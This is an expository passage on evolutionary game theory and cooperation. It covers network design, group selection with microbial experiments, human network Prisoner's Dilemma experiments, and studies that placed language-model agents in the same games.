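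### Networks built to promote cooperation

Among networks whose links all have equal strength, Allen and colleagues' cluster of stars brought the critical ratio down to 1.5. It remained unclear whether any network could have a lower ratio, or whether one could promote cooperation under stronger selection when b/c was below 2. In *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games*, Svoboda and Chatterjee (2025) showed how to construct a network that promotes cooperation for any given b/c above 1 and any given selection strength. Each network also works for a range of values around the given ones.

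Their earlier paper, *Density amplifiers of cooperation for spatial games* (2024), shows how such a design can work under strong selection. It uses Nowak and May's payoffs and, in one version, their rule of copying the highest-earning neighbour. Under these payoffs, a defector earns T from a cooperator. The network is a long chain of alternating large and small hubs. For T = 3, each large hub has 90 neighbours, 84 of them leaves, and none of the 90 has more than nine neighbours.

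A defector with nine neighbours can earn at most 27. Once a cooperating large hub has more than 27 cooperating neighbours, it never switches, because none of its neighbours can earn more. A cooperating large hub needs only a few cooperating neighbours to start converting its leaves, and a long enough chain almost certainly has such a hub at the start. Cooperation then spreads along the whole chain. Even if only a small share of the population cooperates at first, the probability of a full takeover approaches 1 as the chain grows, and the number of steps grows at most with the square of the population size.

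These proofs show that such networks exist, but not that they are common. The chain for T = 3 needs hubs with ten times as many neighbours as the small hubs beside them, and the required number grows with the square of T. The cluster of stars has a critical ratio below its average number of neighbours, but none of the 1.3 million random networks did. The four real networks have critical ratios of 56 or more. Choosing every link can make cooperation succeed at almost any b/c, but a population whose links formed for other reasons may need a very large b/c.

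### What can be computed

The exact formula requires a meeting time for every pair of individuals. A network of 100 has 4,950 pairs, and one of 5,000 has about 12.5 million. The computation grows only polynomially with population size, but Wang and colleagues report that a laptop runs out of memory at around 1,000 individuals, and that the largest network in the literature has about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000. Most real networks have few links per individual, and approximate methods can use this to reduce the computation.

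Outcomes are much harder to calculate under strong selection. Under weak selection, payoffs only slightly disturb drift, so it is enough to follow pairs of individuals, but under strong selection the next step can depend on the entire arrangement of strategies. A network of 20 individuals has about a million arrangements, and one of 100 has about 10³⁰. In 2015, Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak proved that a shortcut that works for every network is unlikely to exist. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* describes determining the outcome without weak selection as PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows as a power of the problem's size. Computer scientists know no efficient method for such problems and doubt that one exists. The result does not rule out exact answers for particular networks, such as stars or Svoboda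 and Chatterjee's chains.

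## Groups, islands and migration

The network models had one individual at each position, but many animals and microbes live in groups whose members can all meet each other, with little contact between groups. Population geneticists call such groups demes or islands. In the donation game, defectors outreproduce cooperators inside every group, as the replicator equation predicts. But groups with more cooperators may grow faster, which can raise the cooperators' share of the whole population.

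### Losing in every group, gaining overall

*Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2009) illustrates this with three groups. The table uses an assumed starting size of 100 members per group.

| Group | Cooperators at the start | Growth | Cooperators at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 of 100 (75%) | 4.5-fold | 315 of 450 (70%) |
| 2 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 3-fold | 135 of 300 (45%) |
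| 3 | 25 of 100 (25%) | 1.5-fold | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| All | 150 of 300 (50%) | 3-fold | 480 of 900 (53.3%) |

In an example of Simpson's paradox, the share of cooperators falls by five percentage points in every group but rises by 3.3 points overall, because the most cooperative group grows from a third of the population to half of it.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects. If group i starts with a share p_i of cooperators and grows by a factor g_i, the overall share changes by

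Δp = [cov(g_i, p_i) + average(g_i Δp_i)] / average(g_i)

The covariance measures how strongly a group's growth is associated with its share of cooperators. Here it is 0.25, and the losses within groups contribute −0.15. Dividing their sum, 0.10, by the average growth of 3 gives a Δp of about 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. If all three groups had started with 50% cooperators, the covariance would have been zero and the overall share of cooperators would have fallen to 45%.

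### Why small founding groups matter

Chance alone can make groups differ. If each group starts with F founders drawn at random from a population with a share p of cooperators, the variance of that share among groups is p(1−p)/F. At p = 50%, the standard deviation is 35 percentage points with two founders, 11 with 20 and 3.5 with 200. Drift therefore creates enough variation for the effect only if the groups start small.

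Chuang and colleagues tested this with two engineered strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers release a signal molecule that switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance in any cell it enters. Non-producers respond to the signal but don't make it. In a medium with antibiotic, non-producers grew faster than producers in every mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew more. When the researchers pooled ten mixtures that ranged from about 10% to 95% producers, the overall share of producers had risen by 10.5 percentage points on average after 12 to 13 hours.

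They then let chance create the differences by diluting an even mixture so heavily that each of 288 small wells received only a few cells. They let the cells multiply without antibiotic, moved them to antibiotic for 12 hours, and then pooled all the wells. They tried averages from 2.4 to 200 founders per well, and the producers' overall share rose only when the average was small enough. With an average of 2.4 founders, about 21% of wells should contain only producers, another 21% only non-producers, and 9% no cells at all. With an average of 19.2, practically every well should contain both types.

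In the last experiment, Chuang and colleagues repeated the dilution, growth and pooling five times, with two to three founders per well on average. Producers rose from 10% of the population to more than 95%. At the start, only about seven of the 288 wells would have contained producers alone, but the populations in those wells grew the most and contributed the most cells to the next round.

### How long the gain lasts without regrouping

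The gain disappears if the groups stay separate for too long. Chuang and colleagues point out that once cultures stop growing, those with 20% and 80% producers reach similar sizes. The most cooperative groups then no longer make up a larger part of the total population, but producers have still lost share within groups.

Becker, Wienand and colleagues (2018), in *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity*, studied groups of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*. Producers secrete a molecule that collects scarce iron for all the cells around them, and they grow 3–10% more slowly than non-producers under equal conditions. Each group started with thousands of cells, too many for chance to make the proportion of producers differ much between groups, so the researchers mixed the strains in random proportions. The producers' overall share first rose, because groups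 with more producers began to expand earlier, and then fell. Groups with few producers could catch up because the molecule is stable and accumulates, and concentrations above about one micromole per litre do not speed up growth further.

Cooperators can make a lasting gain if cooperation increases a group's final size as well as its growth rate. De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013), in *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, whose cells secrete a lubricant that lets the colony spread over a surface. Colonies of producers reached the edge of a nine-centimetre dish within a day, while colonies of non-producers stayed less than a centimetre wide and ran short of nutrients. In simulations based on these experiments, producers could still take over after 48 hours. When cooperation only sped up growth, as in the *E. coli* system, producers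 lost after 48 hours, however much the groups differed at the start.

Even the lasting benefit required groups that differed greatly in their mix of strains. When the two strains were equally common overall, producers gained only if the variance among groups was more than 53% of its maximum, the value when every colony contains a single strain. To take over completely, they needed more than 84%. De Vargas Roditi and colleagues calculate that random dilution would produce this much variation only with an average of 0.65 founding cells per colony, which would leave about half of the sites empty.

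### Repeated growth and merging

Ribière, Abbara and Bitbol (2026), in *Promotion of cooperation in deme-structured populations with growth-merging dynamics*, calculated when repeated regrouping can preserve the gain. Their model has m groups and repeats three steps:

1. Each group starts with F founders and grows for a time t towards a maximum size K, which is the same for all groups. Members play the donation game within their group, and payoffs slightly change their growth rates.
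2. All the groups merge, so larger groups contribute more individuals.
3. F random individuals from the merged population found each new group.

In one example of a single growth phase, five groups start with 20 members each and between 10% and 90% cooperators, with K = 1,000, b = 10, c = 1 and w = 0.001. The cooperators' overall share rises by about 0.12 percentage points, peaking when the groups are a little over a quarter full. The gain is gone after about 5.5 units of time, when the groups are more than 80% full, and if they fill up completely, cooperators end about 0.07 points below where they started. (In one unit of time, a small group grows by a factor of about 2.7.)

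Over a full cycle, a share X of cooperators changes on average by wsX(1−X), where

s = [(m−1)/(mF)] G − [(F−1)/F] L

G = (b−c)t / [1 + Fe^t/(K−F)]

L = b ln[(F(K−1)e^t + F − K)/(K(F−1))] − c ln[(F(e^t−1) + K)/K] − (b−c)t

G measures the extra growth of cooperative groups, and L measures the cooperators' losses within groups. Their multipliers come from random founding. More founders make groups more alike, which weakens the effect of G and strengthens the effect of L. Cooperators gain on average if s is positive. This condition does not depend on X, so if it holds in one cycle, it holds in every cycle. The gain from a single growth phase is temporary, but merging and refounding before the groups fill up can renew it until cooperators take over.

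For five groups with K = 1,000 and t = 3, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Founders per group | Critical b/c |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 66 |
| 50 | About 420 |
| 100 | None |

The critical ratio also depends on the length of the growth phase, t. With ten founders per group, it is 55 at t = 1, 25 at t = 3 and 58 at t = 5, and by t = 7 no benefit is large enough. If groups could grow without limit, the ratio would approach (mF−1)/(m−1) after a long growth phase. This limit is 12.25 for five groups of ten founders and close to F when there are very many groups.

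The same thresholds determine whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. With ten founders per group, t = 3, w = 0.0005 and b/c = 50, its chance is about 2.14%, compared with 2% for a neutral mutant. The advantage is small because selection is weak, and the formula applies only if w is much smaller than 1/(mF). In simulations where individual births were random, cooperators did somewhat better. An extra cooperator born early speeds up its group's growth, while an extra defector slows it down.

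Merging matters because it lets larger groups contribute more, which biologists call hard selection. Under soft selection, a group's contribution does not depend on its size. Ribière and colleagues report that population structure never favoured cooperation in their team's earlier model of groups linked by migration under soft selection. Cooperative groups still grew faster, but this did not give them more descendants in other groups.

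Evolution can also change the number of founders. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (2017) describes simulated microbes that cannot grow without a shared product. When cheaters spread, the whole population collapses. As it shrinks, the groups differ more from one another, and some by chance contain only cooperators. The population recovers from these groups.

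Small founding groups can hinder cooperation when it requires two different types. In *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities*, Van Tatenhove-Pel, de Groot and colleagues (2021) used water droplets suspended in oil to grow strains of lactic acid bacteria that feed one another. The outcome depended on how often partners landed in the same droplet and how well cheaters could grow without partners.

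### Groups that split and replace one another

In 2006, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak proposed a model in which groups themselves reproduce. The population is divided into m groups, each with at most n members. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring joins its group. If the group then exceeds n members, it splits in two with probability q, and one of the m groups, chosen at random, disappears to keep the number of groups constant. With probability 1 − q, the group does not split, and a random member of it dies instead.

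If groups split very rarely, nearly all of them are full, and each comes to contain a single strategy long before it splits. Under weak selection, a lone cooperator's descendants must therefore first take over their own group, and then that group's descendants must replace all the other groups.

First, its descendants must take over its own group. The formula for a well-mixed population of n gives this a probability of

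(1/n) × {1 − (w/2)[b + c(n−1)]}

Second, that group's descendants must replace all the others. Members of a cooperative group each earn b−c, so the group splits 1 + w(b−c) times as often as a group of defectors. The groups behave like individuals in a Moran process with a constant advantage, and the probability of success is

(1/m) × [1 + (w/2)(m−1)(b−c)]

Multiplying these gives the cooperator's overall chance, which exceeds the neutral value of 1/(nm) if the advantage between groups outweighs the disadvantage within them:

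(m−1)(b−c) > b + c(n−1)

This rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m−2), or approximately b/c > 1 + n/m when there are many groups. Cooperation is easier to favor when groups are small, because defectors have fewer chances to use their advantage within a group, and when there are many groups, because a cooperative group has more chances to use its advantage over other groups. With only two groups, cooperation is not favored however large the benefit.

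Migration gives defectors a way into cooperative groups. Suppose that each offspring moves to another group with a small probability λ. For many large groups, the condition becomes

b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q

where λ/q is the average number of migrants for each split. A migrant defector is more likely to take over a group of cooperators than a migrant cooperator is to take over a group of defectors, and the more migrants there are between splits, the more this counts. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, give the exact weak-selection formula, which yields the following thresholds for a population of 1,000.

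| Population | No migration | One migrant per split | Five migrants per split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 groups of 10 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 50 groups of 20 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 19.9 |

Lehmann and colleagues derived the condition from kin selection theory, which Traulsen and Nowak had doubted was possible. They also showed that the condition does not depend on group splits being rare. In their second model, all adults reproduce and die together, and every group competes to found new groups in each generation. The condition is the same, except that 2n times the migration rate replaces λ/q. In groups of ten, a migration rate of 5% raises the threshold by 1.

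Both models need competition between whole groups, because local competition among relatives can otherwise cancel the benefit of helping. Both also assume that a new group is equally likely to replace any other, an assumption that *The cancellation effect at the group level* finds throughout the existing literature on group selection. If new groups mostly replaced their neighbours, and neighbouring groups had often split from the same parent, cooperative groups would lose some of their advantage by replacing one another.

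Dividing a population can even reduce cooperation. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) compares simulations of repeated games with rare mutation in a well-mixed population of 200 and in 100 groups of two. In the well-mixed population, almost everyone eventually cooperated when the benefit of cooperation was moderate or large. In the groups of two, the cooperation rate was about one half, whatever the benefit.

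### Belonging to several groups

People usually belong to several groups at once, such as a workplace, a neighbourhood and a club, and they may join groups whose members are doing well. *Evolutionary dynamics in set structured populations* (Tarnita, Antal and colleagues, 2009) models this with N individuals and M groups, called sets. Each individual belongs to K sets and plays the donation game with others once for every set they share. Learners choose a role model from the whole population, with probability proportional to payoff, and copy its strategy and set memberships. Successful sets therefore gain members. With probability v, a learner joins random sets instead of copying the role model's.

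Under weak selection and rare strategy mutation, cooperators in a large population are more common than defectors in the long run if

b/c > [K/(M−K)](ν+2) + [M/(M−K)](ν²+3ν+3)/[ν(ν+2)]

where ν = 2Nv. With ten sets and one membership each, the critical ratio is about 18 at ν = 0.1, 2.1 at ν = 3 and 12 at ν = 100. When people rarely explore new sets, everyone ends up in the same one. When they explore too often, cooperators do not stay together long enough to benefit from one another. At the best rate of exploration, the threshold is about 1 + 2√(K/M) if K is much smaller than M, or 1.2 for one membership among 100 sets.

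Extra memberships make it harder for cooperators to avoid defectors. In a population of 100 with ten sets, the lowest possible threshold rises from 2.17 with one membership to 7.94 with five. But if cooperators help only those who share all five of their sets, this minimum falls to 1.16. Few people share all five sets by chance, so cooperators mostly help others who learned from the same role models. Defectors can still copy a successful cooperator's memberships.

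## Network experiments with people and language models

Experimenters test whether structure raises cooperation by placing people on a network, where they play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours for many rounds and earn real money. In each round, a player chooses one action towards all neighbours. In the usual control condition, the computer reshuffles the positions every round. Shuffling keeps cooperators from forming clusters, but it also stops players from rewarding or punishing the same people later. If people cooperate more with fixed neighbours, the cause could be clustering or reciprocity.

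### Two lattice experiments

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played on a 4 × 4 grid with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. The neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten. With each neighbour, a player earned €0.30 if both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected. A defector earned €0.40 from a cooperator, who got nothing. Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with changing ones. It then declined in both conditions, which did not differ significantly in any round after correction for multiple comparisons.

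A 4 × 4 grid leaves little room for clusters. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students on a 13 × 13 grid with eight neighbours each, following Nowak and May's simulations closely. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. The same students played three times:

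| Part | Rounds | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | 47 | Above 50% at first, then low and roughly steady after about 25 rounds |
| Neighbours shuffled every round | 60 | About 20% throughout |
| Fixed neighbours, new positions | 58 | 32% at first, then about the same low level |

If the payoff for mutual cooperation is set to 1, a defector's payoff from a cooperator is T = 10/7, or about 1.43. At this T, a block of nine cooperators grows if everyone copies their highest-earning neighbour. When Grujić and colleagues simulated that rule on the same grid, the population ended up with either no cooperators or almost all cooperators, and never settled near the students' 20%.

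### How people update

The students often changed strategy even when no neighbour used a different one they could copy. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. The first figure comes from only 45 cases, since such neighbourhoods were rare, but the second comes from 1,400. These spontaneous changes act as mutations and break up clusters. If five adjacent cooperators each had a 28% chance of defecting, all five would cooperate again only 19% of the time.

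About 62% of the early choices matched the rule of copying the highest-earning neighbour. Choosing randomly between the two actions would match the rule half the time, so this is weaker evidence for copying than it seems. Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the decline in cooperation by assuming that players chose at random 76% of the time at the start and about 30% by the end, and otherwise copied the highest-earning neighbour. With that much randomness, simulations with fixed and changing neighbours gave almost identical results.

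Payoffs did have some influence. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi rule to the students' choices and estimated a selection intensity of about 1.2, with payoffs in euros. At that intensity, a player copies a neighbour who earned 50 cents more about 65% of the time, and one who earned the same 50% of the time. Selection was therefore much weaker than under the strict copying in Nowak and May's model, but too strong for weak-selection results to apply safely.

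On the larger grid, more than 70% of choices matched the best earner's action. Grujić and colleagues then shuffled the players' positions in the data a thousand times, leaving each player's sequence of actions intact. Choices in the shuffled data matched the best earner's action about as often, so the matches were no more frequent than expected by chance. In a questionnaire afterwards, no student mentioned copying the best earner. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, noted that earlier work had produced little or no evidence that people in such games copy more successful opponents.

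The number of neighbours who had just cooperated, together with a student's own last action, predicted the student's next choice. In the third part of the experiment, players who had just cooperated were more likely than not to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected seldom cooperated, and were slightly less likely to do so when more of their neighbours had. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. They classed 91 of the 169 players in this part as conditional cooperators, 69 as always or mostly defecting, and nine as always or mostly cooperating. In the shuffled part, conditional cooperators no longer rewarded cooperation, which suggests that they had been reciprocating with particular neighbours.

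This behaviour removes the usual advantage of a cluster of cooperators. If people respond to what their neighbours did and not to what they earned, the cluster's high earnings don't lead others to copy it. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, modelled a population of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

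*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compares several ways moody conditional cooperators might change their tendencies over time. Only reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked well for them, reproduces all the experimental results.

### A large lattice and an uneven network

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested the prediction on 1,229 high-school students in the Spanish region of Aragón. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 played on an uneven network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The payoffs were again 7, 10, 0 and 0, this time in experimental currency. The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with shuffled ones.

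With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40% and then slowly to about 30%. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical. Hubs did not cooperate significantly more or less than other players. As on the smaller grid, players responded to their neighbours' actions and their own last action, and differences in payoff did not predict what they did next.

The experiment is strong evidence about how people behave but a less direct test of the advantage that hubs have in simulations, which depends on players comparing total payoffs. The students' screens showed payoffs divided by the number of neighbours. This hid the hubs' larger totals, so even a student who wanted to copy the richest neighbour had no particular reason to copy a hub.

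The shuffled rounds also came second, with the same students. Cooperation was low from the start of those rounds, but everyone had played 51 rounds by then. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* notes that the larger experiments used the same players for both treatments. Its own comparison found no significant difference between spatial and non-spatial games in the level of cooperation or in how players updated their strategies.

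### Stable cooperation on rings

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that most earlier experiments had offered too small a benefit for the number of neighbours, because the rule for regular networks requires b/c to exceed k. They therefore arranged players on rings and varied both b/c and k. A cooperator paid 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points. After every round, players saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

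In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale University played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Players kept their positions in seven groups and changed positions every round in six. Cooperation stayed high in the fixed groups, with no significant decline, but fell in the shuffled groups. In the second half, the fixed groups cooperated significantly more than the shuffled groups (p = 0.039).

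In the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online to play 15 rounds in groups of about 24. They gave players two, four or six neighbours (k) and set b/c at 2, 4 or 6, which made nine combinations. On fixed rings, cooperation dropped at first and then levelled off in the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, but kept falling in the other six. It also kept falling in the shuffled controls, which they ran for those first three combinations. No more than about 60% of players cooperated in the final round of any treatment.

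Clusters appeared only where b/c exceeded k. Cooperators there had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. A high b/c alone does not explain the result, because the difference between the two sets of combinations remained after Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c. For final-round cooperation, however, the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

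Repetition alone does not explain the result either, because players also kept the same neighbours in the six combinations where cooperation declined. Reciprocity could still have contributed, since a larger benefit and fewer neighbours both make it easier to sustain cooperation by reciprocating. The shuffled controls removed both reciprocity and clustering, so they cannot separate the two effects.

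### Why the experiments disagree

Comparing the experiments requires converting their payoffs to a common scale. For a game with payoffs 1, S, T and 0, the equivalent of b/c is (1 + T − S)/(T − S − 1). The Spanish payoffs have S = 0 and T = 10/7, so this ratio is 17/3, or about 5.7. The table compares the ratio with the exact weak-selection threshold for a regular network of each size under death–birth updating.

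| Network | Neighbours (k) | b/c or equivalent | Critical ratio | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grids | 4 | 3 | 7 | Declined |
| 13 × 13 grid | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | Declined |
| 25 × 25 grid | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Declined |
| Uneven network of 604 | 3.1 on average | 5.7 | Depends on the exact links | Declined |
| Laboratory rings of about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Stable |
| Online rings of about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
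| Online rings of about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |

(The test for stability online combined the last two rows.)

The theory therefore predicts the decline on the two smaller grids. Rand and colleagues found that several other experiments with no network effect also did not meet the condition. For example, one by Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts had an effective b/c of 2.67 with five neighbours. Some also did not show players their neighbours' payoffs, so nobody could copy the best earner.

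The 25 × 25 grid is harder to explain, since its ratio of 5.7 is well above the threshold. Rand and colleagues point out that it was a single run of one network, and suggest that high-school students may have experimented more than older players. Such random changes raise the threshold. In the online rings, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c exceeded k, and 14.1% of the time when it did not. At a rate of 5.1%, the theoretical threshold for four neighbours rises from 4 to 4.99. A somewhat higher rate among the Spanish students could have raised it above 5.7.

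If people abandon cooperation less often when it is worthwhile, as these switching rates suggest, the frequent changes blamed for the earlier failures may partly have been a response to unfavourable payoffs. Traulsen and colleagues had treated such changes as spontaneous and concluded that they make structure irrelevant. At a switching rate of 5.1%, five adjacent cooperators would all cooperate again 77% of the time, compared with 19% at the rate on the 4 × 4 grids.

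It remains unclear why a rule derived for players who copy successful neighbours should predict the behaviour of people who mostly don't. Rand and colleagues suggest that the rule may work because help from a single neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating when b exceeds ck. People who are willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would then continue with just one cooperating neighbour. This doesn't fit the Spanish experiments well, because cooperation declined there even though a cooperator never earned less than zero, the payoff for mutual defection.

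Fixed networks can help people sustain cooperation, but the direct evidence comes from small groups on rings, where players had few neighbours and cooperation had high benefits. The largest experiment to meet the same condition found no such effect. Many separate runs on a large grid, some with b/c above the threshold and some with it below, would show whether the network, the players or chance explains the difference.

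### Letting people choose their partners

Letting players change partners has a clearer effect on cooperation. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), players began on random networks with b/c = 2 and an average of 3.25 neighbours, which is unfavourable to cooperation if the links are fixed. Cooperation did no better with fixed neighbours than with shuffled ones, and it also failed when players could change their links only occasionally, but it stayed high when they could change them often. Players tended to drop defectors and form links with cooperators, so defectors lost partners.

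This agrees with the theory of rewiring, in which links must change quickly enough relative to strategies. It does not require anyone to copy a successful neighbour, and the players in this experiment could not see what their neighbours earned.

### Language models in the same experiments

Researchers have repeated some of these experiments with a language model agent at each position on the network. In every round, the agent's prompt describes what its neighbours did and sometimes what they earned, and the agent chooses an action. An agent copies a successful neighbour's strategy only if the model happens to respond to the prompt that way or if the researchers add a copying rule. The formulas for takeovers and critical ratios therefore do not apply directly to these agents.

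Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the instructions from the ring experiments and told them to pretend to be human. They used groups of 8 and 25 agents and ran each setting five times. With 25 agents, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the values of b/c and k. GPT-4 cooperated a lot when it had two neighbours and b/c was above 2, but much less when it had more neighbours. In the groups of eight, with two neighbours and b/c = 6, GPT-4 cooperated more when its partners changed every round than when they stayed the same, whereas people had cooperated more when their partners stayed the same.

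Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used the two networks from the experiment in Aragón, with the same payoffs and the same sequence of shuffled neighbours. The prompts called the two actions "green" and "brown", to make it less likely that a model would recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma. They first tried nine models on the grid:

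- Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and a version of each with altered alignment
- Llama 4 (16x17b)
- DeepSeek LLM with 7 and 67 billion parameters
- Qwen3 32B
- SmolLM2.1 7B

The models cooperated at very different rates, and Qwen3 cooperated the most. Llama 4 came closest to the students, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the main comparison. The table gives the average share of rounds in which each player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

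| Network | Students | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, shuffled neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, shuffled neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The averages differ by four to nine percentage points. Like the students, the Llama 4 agents cooperated less after the first rounds and then levelled off, and they cooperated about as much on the grid as on the uneven network when neighbours were fixed. Some of this agreement arises because the researchers chose the model that came closest to the human average on the grid. On the uneven network, shuffling lowered cooperation among the students but raised it among the agents.

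The agents matched the students less well in individual behaviour. Some students cooperated almost always and others almost never, but the agents were much more alike, especially on the grid. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, a simulation in which every player cooperated with the same fixed probability came closer to the students' range of behaviour than Llama 4 did.

The agents also followed different rules from the students. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared how likely students and agents were to cooperate for each share of cooperating neighbours. Among players on the fixed grid who had just cooperated, the two probabilities differed by an average of 39 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced the average difference to 25 points. A population of agents can therefore cooperate about as much as people do while following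 different rules, so it does not reliably predict what people would do if the payoffs or the network changed.

### Language models on other networks

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) compared four kinds of network, each with 50 LLaMA-3.2-3B agents. Each agent's prompt gave it one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and agents chose a separate action for each neighbour. The table shows the average share of links on which both agents cooperated.

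| Network | 20 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours | 47.8% | 52.1% |
| Small-world, 10% of links rewired | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Small-world, 50% of links rewired | 36.7% | 44.4% |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 46.9% |

Qiu concludes that long-range links let defectors exploit distant groups, while the high clustering of regular networks protects cooperators. But clustering can't explain the ranking, because the regular network in these simulations had the lowest clustering of the four, at 0.09, and the small-world network with 10% rewiring had the highest, at 0.34. The harmful effect of rewiring also appeared with two other models, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3, and in populations of up to 300.

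The personality types assigned to hubs had a large effect on cooperation. When the best-connected 10% of agents on a scale-free network had a sociable, considerate type (ESFJ), both agents cooperated on 67.5% of links, compared with 43.8% with random types and 28.0% when the hubs had a commanding, goal-driven type (ENTJ). This effect could occur without any spread of behaviour, because a link counts as cooperative only if both agents cooperate, so changing a few hubs directly changes the result on their many links. Removing the record of past games with each neighbour hardly affected cooperation, which suggests that the assigned personalities mattered more than reciprocity.

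Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, let agents drop a neighbour or add a new one after each round. Groups of eight played 16 rounds, and each agent started with $1. Cooperating cost $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10. The table shows cooperation rates when all eight agents used the same model.

| Model | Small-world start | Scale-free start | Random start |
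|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi-3 mini | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Fardnia and colleagues credit the random structure with raising cooperation, but the networks also differed in their number of links. In the runs that mixed all four models, agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours on the small-world network, 3.5 on the scale-free one and 2.5 on the random one. Each agent had only seven possible neighbours, so the small-world network was almost a well-mixed population. Having more neighbours also made cooperation harder to sustain. An agent that cooperates with six defectors can keep going for only three rounds before the rules force it to defect, but with two defectors it can keep going for ten. The experiment had no condition with fixed links, so it does not show whether choosing partners helped cooperation.

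The wording of the prompt affected cooperation more than the type of network did. In the mixed groups, overall cooperation ranged from 66% on the small-world network to 76% on the random one. Across prompts, it ranged from 65% with neutral instructions to 93% when the prompt asked agents to maximise society's wealth. Telling agents to maximise their own wealth also raised cooperation, to 89%.
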